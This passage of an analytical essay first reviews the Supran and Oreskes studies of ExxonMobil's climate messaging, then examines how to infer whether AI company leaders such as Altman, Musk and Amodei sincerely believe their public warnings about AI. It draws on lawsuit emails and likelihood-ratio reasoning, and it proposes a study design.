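In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) pointed out that Swarup had mentioned ExxonMobil's request for Neuendorf's review but not that the company had paid for it. They added that her report was written to defend the company against lawsuits and had never been peer-reviewed. These are good reasons to read her report carefully, but they don't show that she was wrong, and the reply doesn't go through her objections to the coding.

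Oreskes and Supran (2017) had addressed the charge of bias before she made it. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, they acknowledged that they had started with views about the company, and argued that objectivity means using objective methods and being willing to change one's mind. That is a sensible standard, and hiding the source of each passage from the coders is one such method.

Supran and Oreskes answered the other objections much better in an addendum, also from 2020. For it, they searched a newspaper archive for advertisements that mentioned either company along with climate-related words. Adding the results to the original collection gave them 1,448 documents. Eight research assistants helped remove the irrelevant ones, and the two historians coded the remaining 267.

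The larger search found 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, up from 26 in the original collection. Including the additional advertorials lowered the share expressing doubt from 81% to 72% and raised the share acknowledging human-caused warming from 12% to 21%. The original collection therefore made the company look somewhat worse than the fuller record does, but doubt was still more than three times as common as acknowledgement.

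The addendum also separated the advertorials published after the merger. Of the 16 from 2000 to 2004 that took a position, 12 (75%) expressed doubt. That leaves 16 of 23 (70%) for the earlier years. The merged company's advertorials therefore expressed doubt at least as often as Mobil's had, so the contrast remains when Mobil's are excluded.

The historians also argued that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both its parent companies. That may matter in court, but it doesn't help show whether one speaker told two audiences different things. More relevant is a 1983 Mobil report that discussed how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could warm the planet, because it shows that Mobil knew about the concern before it ran the advertorials. Still, a few Mobil documents can't replace a full set of internal documents like Exxon's.

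### What survives

The finding about the merged company still holds. In 2004, for example, one ExxonMobil publication referred to the contribution of human emissions to the forces that warm the climate, while an advertorial from the same year said that scientific uncertainties limited any judgement about the human role in recent climate change. A change in the mix of documents can't explain this difference, because the company, year and subject were the same.

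This contrast is between two kinds of public text, though. Of the 20 internal documents that take a position, only 4 date from 1989 to 2004, too few to compare what the company said in private and in public during those years. The two kinds had different writers as well as different readers, since scientists wrote the research papers and the advertorials were the company's public relations. The difference in writers hardly matters for judging whether the company was consistent, but it would matter a great deal in a study of one chief executive.

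The earlier part of the comparison is weaker. Exxon memos from the 1980s and Mobil advertisements from the 1990s can't show that either company contradicted itself, and Neuendorf was right to object to treating the two companies as one.

Her point about the coders is also valid, but it's unclear how much it matters in practice. When the two historians both coded a sample of 36 documents, they agreed well, with an alpha of 0.85 for the overall position on human-caused warming, but they could still have shared a bias. They did publish quotations to support their codes, and they say ExxonMobil has never disputed the coding of any document. Supran and Oreskes's later study, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), used an algorithm to compare the wording of 180 documents and again found that the company emphasised some subjects in public and avoided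 others. That comparison didn't depend on a coder's opinion of ExxonMobil, but it couldn't correct for the choice of documents.

Neuendorf is right that the study can't measure the advertorials' effect on newspaper readers, because it contains no evidence about what they came to believe. So it can't show that the company "misled the public," if that means readers came to hold false beliefs. But it does provide evidence that the company published misleading statements, because anyone can compare the advertorials with what scientists, including the company's own, had already concluded.

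The advertorials also show the danger of relying on a single venue. From 2005 to 2009, ExxonMobil mostly stopped using them to cast doubt on human-caused warming. Fifteen of them acknowledged it, nearly always by implication, and 13 of those used the word "risk". But in a 2008 interview about climate science, the company's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said, "Anybody that tells you that they got this figured out is not being truthful." Someone who read only the advertorials would miss this and conclude that ExxonMobil had changed its position. The historians chose that quotation instead of sampling his interviews, so it shows that he expressed doubt outside the New York Times advertorials, but not how often.

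## Can a change in public words show a change of belief?

Comparing executives' public words with what they say in private is the most direct way to find out whether the public words reflect their beliefs. C. Marlene Fiol made the first such comparison, by her own account, in *Corporate Communications* (1995). She examined ten years of internal and public documents from the forest products industry, looking in both sets at whether executives evaluated events and situations as good or bad and how much control they thought they had. She then tested whether the internal and public results rose and fell together.

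Executives' public and private statements about how much control they had were linked, but their statements about whether events were good or bad showed no significant link. For example, a timber executive might call falling prices a threat in an internal memo and an opportunity in the annual report, yet say in both that the company could do little about them. An outsider could learn about his private view from his public remark about control, but not from his public optimism.

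Language about catastrophe and abundance mostly describes bad and good outcomes. If Fiol's finding holds for AI leaders, researchers usually count the language least likely to match what leaders say in private. Remarks about control, such as whether anyone can slow AI down, would be a better guide.

That is far from certain, because she studied one industry decades ago, and a missing correlation may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal one. A correlation also doesn't show that public and private statements agree. If executives rated their control at 2, 3 and 4 out of 10 in private and at 6, 7 and 8 in public, the correlation would be perfect, even though every public score was 4 points higher. Executives also write internal documents for colleagues and superiors, so these documents show what executives told each other, which may not be what they thought.

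### Private messages from Musk's lawsuit

Nobody outside the AI companies has an archive like Fiol's, but a lawsuit has made a small part of one public. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman over the company's departure from its nonprofit origins, and many of the founders' emails and texts were released before a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Three of the exchanges deal with subjects that the same people were discussing publicly at about the same time.

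The earliest is from 2015, the year of Altman's alarmed blog post about machine intelligence. On 25 May he told Musk he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces his answer, "almost definitely not", and his conclusion that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of his proposed lab. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

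These emails fit Altman's public alarm, but they are also what someone might write to win over Musk, who Platformer recalls had said of AI in 2014, "We are summoning the demon." Altman wanted Musk's money and name, so he had a reason to sound worried whether or not he was.

The May email is more informative about control. Leach inferred from Altman's 2023 testimony that he considered AI inevitable, though he never said so to the senators. He had said almost exactly that to Musk in that email eight years earlier, which makes her inference more plausible.

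In June 2015 Altman also suggested delaying a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, then releasing it with a line saying the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. Speakers may therefore time a public statement to suit a publicity plan, and may have reached the view months before.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders gave interviews praising open-source AI. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded them an email objecting that this approach could be very dangerous. The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), names Hassabis as the email's author. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered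 "Yup" to his email.

The founders didn't keep this reservation entirely to themselves. Eleven weeks later another co-founder, Greg Brockman, drafted answers for a fact checker at Wired magazine, in which he said that OpenAI might eventually hold back a dangerous technology but did not mention recruitment. Musk had told Altman in private that the whole point of the launch announcement, which promised to benefit "humanity as a whole", was to attract top talent. A coder would be right to count that promise as abundance language, but wouldn't know that it was partly meant to recruit staff.

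In the most recent of the three exchanges, on 18 February 2023, Altman texted Musk to say how much Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised for the hurt but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman replied, "i agree with that" (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). The reply fits with his "lights out for all of us" remark of the month before and the extinction statement he signed in May.

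But Altman was trying to calm a powerful critic, and he would probably have agreed whatever he believed. Nine days earlier, he had asked in another message whether it would be a good idea to tweet something nice about Musk. He may also have been agreeing about who would control AI rather than about extinction, since he had just told Musk that nobody should have sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

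Litigants also chose which messages to release. OpenAI (2024) published a selection under the headline "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". It blacked out some passages and added a heading to each group of emails to argue its case. The dispute was about ownership and structure, so conversations about extinction were less likely to become evidence. Counting mentions of catastrophe in these messages would therefore be a poor measure of how often the founders discussed it. Most of the messages also date from 2015 to 2018, too early to show whether anyone's private views changed during the AI boom.

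Even people with plenty of private evidence struggled to work out what Altman wanted. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told him they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They worked with him and could question him whenever they liked, which no outside researcher can do.

Strategic messages can still be informative. Eric Min, a political scientist, analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. The governments were trying to influence each other, yet he found that their private messages conveyed information more precisely than their public ones. Material actions shaped leaders' views of the other side more than either kind of message did.

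### Weighing the two explanations

With so little private evidence, a researcher mostly has to infer beliefs from public words. She needs to ask how likely the pattern she sees would be if the leader's beliefs had changed, and how likely it would be if only his message had. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which tells her how far to move her opinion:

new odds = old odds × (probability if belief changed ÷ probability if only the message changed)

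All the probabilities that follow are hypothetical. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between two explanations, that a leader has become less worried or that he has only decided to sound less worried. She then finds that his catastrophe language has declined overall. She thinks such a decline had a 0.8 probability under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. A larger corpus would let her measure the decline more precisely, but it wouldn't help her choose between the explanations.

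Now suppose the decline also appears in what he says, unprompted, to safety researchers. They want to hear about risk, so a leader who had changed only his message would have little reason to soften it there. If she puts the probability of seeing this decline at 0.6 if his beliefs changed and 0.15 if only his message did, the ratio is 4. Even odds then become 4 to 1, an 80% chance that his beliefs changed.

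If she looks for that decline and doesn't find it, then by the same judgement the chance of a change in belief falls from 50% to 32%. The probability of not finding it is 0.4 if the belief changed and 0.85 if it didn't, a ratio of about 0.47.

Her answer also depends on her starting probability. If she had given a change in belief only a 20% chance, the ratio of 4 would raise that to 50%. And 0.15 may be too low, because conferences post their talks online, where investors can watch them. If that probability were 0.4, the ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to only 60%.

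Ratios can be multiplied only when each pattern adds new evidence. If the leader gives the same talk at two safety conferences, counting the ratio of 4 twice would raise the estimate to 94%, even though the second talk is not new evidence.

The calculation assumes that the leader really did soften his language. Coding errors or a change in the mix of venues can make it look softer when neither his beliefs nor his message has changed, so she has to rule those out first.

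Anyone who infers a change of belief from a leader's public words also has to say which belief changed. Amodei's stated estimate of the danger, for example, has hardly changed since 2023, but he has gone from opposing a slowdown to demanding one.

### When the words change everywhere

A leader who has changed his mind should sound different wherever the subject comes up. If he starts talking less about catastrophe in Senate hearings, podcasts and essays within a few months, a change in belief becomes more likely. But a new publicity line can spread just as quickly, because the same staff may help him with all three.

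A leader's statements to different audiences are more informative when those audiences want different things. *Silver Bullet or Ricochet?* found that chief executives' use of metaphor drew more favourable statements from journalists but less favourable assessments from financial analysts. An executive who wanted to please both would therefore vary his language. Similarly, an AI leader who was only managing his image would probably keep warning safety researchers while he reassured investors. If he starts giving both groups the same message, including the group that won't like it, he is more likely to believe it.

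### What happened just before

If leaders change their language after new incentives rather than new evidence, the change is more likely to be in their message than in their beliefs. The softer language of spring 2025 came after an obvious change in incentives. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. When Altman opposed licensing in the Senate three months later, he may have changed his mind, but warning about AI and asking for rules had also become riskier.

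Timing alone rarely shows whether new evidence or new incentives changed a leader's language, because both appear all the time in this industry. Suppose that six important technical results appear each year and that a researcher links a change in language to any result from the previous 30 days. If the six 30-day periods don't overlap, they cover 180 days, so a change on a random date would fall within one of them about half the time. The 30 days after each funding round, hearing or election would include many of the same dates. The researcher should therefore list the events and choose the length of the period before she looks at the trend.

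Checking which claims changed is more useful. A leader who learned something when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 should have become more worried about losing control of AI, but not necessarily about bioweapons or unemployment. If he had only adopted a graver tone, he would probably have sounded graver about all three. Amodei and Altman softened their forecasts about jobs that spring and backed slower development in September, so they weren't simply sounding more or less alarmed about everything. This is only modest evidence that their beliefs changed, because job losses frighten voters and customers, which gave both men good reason to play them down anyway.

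### Statements that cost the speaker something

A statement against the speaker's interest is better evidence of belief because he has less reason to make it unless he thinks it is true. Such statements are harder to find than they seem. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists three proposals from July 2026, each with its own account of the danger:

- Hassabis proposed a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, to test models before release.
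- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who isn't an AI leader in the sense used here, argued that open models help defenders against cyberattacks.
- Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and limits on distillation would make it harder for rivals to copy Anthropic's work. Huang and Amodei may believe what they wrote, but they had reason to write it even if they didn't, so their proposals are very weak evidence of their sincerity.

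A call for slower development seems to go more against a company's interests, but a slowdown that binds every company also protects those in the lead. A leader who slowed down his own company while its rivals carried on would give much better evidence of his beliefs. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, but after a security incident as embarrassing as the attack on Hugging Face, it had other reasons to show it was acting.

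The opposite inference, that a leader who keeps building AI can't really be afraid of it, is also weak. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a blog essay, describes how natural it is to wonder whether people who build AI at full speed while believing it could destroy the world are "some kind of death cult". It also explains their reasoning that if the most careful companies build powerful AI first, they gain time to make it safe before less careful ones catch up. The essay rejects this plan, but somebody could sincerely believe in it. Altman's email of May 2015, in which he hoped someone other than Google would build powerful AI first, relies on a similar argument.

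Musk's conduct is just as hard to interpret. In April 2016, he wrote in a draft reply to a New York Times question that AI should not be "controlled by any one company or person". In September 2017, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that he had shown in negotiations that absolute control of OpenAI was extremely important to him. He may have been a hypocrite, or he may have wanted to control AI himself because he feared the wrong person would. The second explanation fits what he had told Brockman in private, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

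### When beliefs change and words don't

Leaders can also change their minds long before they change their public language. The lawsuit provides one example, though it concerns OpenAI's structure, not the danger of AI. In July 2017, Brockman wrote in a private message that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm 20 months later, in March 2019. Anyone who relied on public announcements would have dated the change to 2019.

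The founders may not have been hiding a settled view all that time. Their negotiations over a for-profit company collapsed in the autumn of 2017, and Altman then wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The delay was partly because they couldn't agree on what should replace that structure.

A leader who grew more afraid of AI might keep repeating his usual lines, perhaps because his lawyers had approved them or because he didn't want to cause panic. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a leader's language stays the same if his beliefs have changed, and an 80% chance if they haven't. If we start out thinking a change in belief is 50% likely, unchanged language lowers that to 33%. Unchanged language is therefore some evidence that his beliefs are stable, but it's still quite possible that they have changed and he hasn't said so.

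### Did the warnings come before the sales pitch?

Some commentators think the leaders never believed their own warnings. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls such theories "clearly false". One of his main arguments is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies.

His best example is Amodei. In October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about them at length. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety. He also worried that AI companies would end up in an arms race and neglect safety.

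The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar point to Canadian members of parliament. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, he said that these concerns go back decades and that the idea that they are a publicity stunt is "demonstrably false". He acknowledged that the chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

The 2013 discussion is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fear to sell Anthropic's products, because the company didn't exist yet. The same argument is much weaker for other leaders. Altman published his 2015 warning less than a year before OpenAI's launch, and by May of that year he was proposing an AI lab to Musk.

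A leader's early concern also can't show how worried he is today, or why he talks about it more in some years than in others. Alexander says the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before, but the 2017 remarks he quotes are about safety research and cooperation between companies, and are much milder than Amodei's 2026 scenario in which AI agents take over the internet. Amodei could have been sincere in both years and either become much more frightened in between or decided to describe his fears more vividly.

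Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. People without a commercial motive often have these fears, so a leader could give the same warnings without one, though the survey doesn't show that any particular leader shares the fears.

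In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, argues that a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product. He reasons that customers will trust a technology to handle their work emails if it is powerful enough to end civilisation, and that investors will pay more for it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares, and he considers the talk of doom "part of that sell, intentional or not".

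Those last three words make his argument compatible with the leaders being completely sincere, so it gives no reason to doubt that they believe what they say. The argument needs evidence that warnings attract customers or investors. His research on more than seventy AI commercials doesn't provide it. The themes he describes there include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, though companies could have used fear in their advertisements if they thought it sold their products.

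Investment in AI and talk of extinction grew at about the same time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for this than clever marketing. ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made people more worried.

Researchers need to know whether warnings help or hurt a company before they can identify a statement against interest. Leaders act against their business interests by continuing to warn if warnings scare investors away, or by stopping if warnings attract them. The Anthropic investors who reportedly wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings seem to have thought the warnings were bad for business. Once the companies' shares trade publicly, researchers could measure how share prices move after an unexpected warning.

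### A study that one team could carry out

A small team could test for a change in belief with material that already exists, mostly recordings of interviews and talks. Altman, Musk and Hassabis would be good subjects because all three had public careers by 2015. The team could add Amodei in a separate analysis that starts later. It would proceed as follows:

1. Choose two types of venue that reward different messages, such as long business interviews and events for safety researchers, and keep both for the whole period.
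2. List every appearance by the three leaders in those venues, including any whose recordings are missing. Transcribe each one in full, with the questions.
3. Publish the codebook before coding begins. It should separate volunteered remarks from prompted ones and warnings from denials. Because of Fiol's result, it should also have a code for how much control the leader thinks people have over AI.
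4. Remove names and dates, shuffle the passages, and have at least two people code a random sample to correct the machine's labels.
5. Publish a list of technical, commercial and political events, and state how soon after an event a change must come to count as following it.

The codebook could also record promises. Duke Fuqua's *The Power and Peril of CEO Promises* describes how a team at Duke University used language models to find chief executives' public promises, then checked what happened afterwards. If a leader promises to delay a product if a safety test goes badly, researchers can later check whether the leader kept that promise, which they can't do with a general expression of concern.

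The number of interviews would limit how small a change the team could detect. Suppose the share of interviews in which a leader volunteered a warning fell from 40% in the first half of the decade to 20% in the second. The team would need about 80 interviews from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 360 from each half to detect a fall from 40% to 30%. It would actually need more in both cases, because interviews that a leader gives in the same week tend to be similar. With three leaders, the team could probably detect a halving but would easily miss a smaller change.

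Before seeing any results, the team should also ask people who disagree about the leaders' sincerity to write down their probabilities for each pattern. This would commit them to how far each possible result should change their view.
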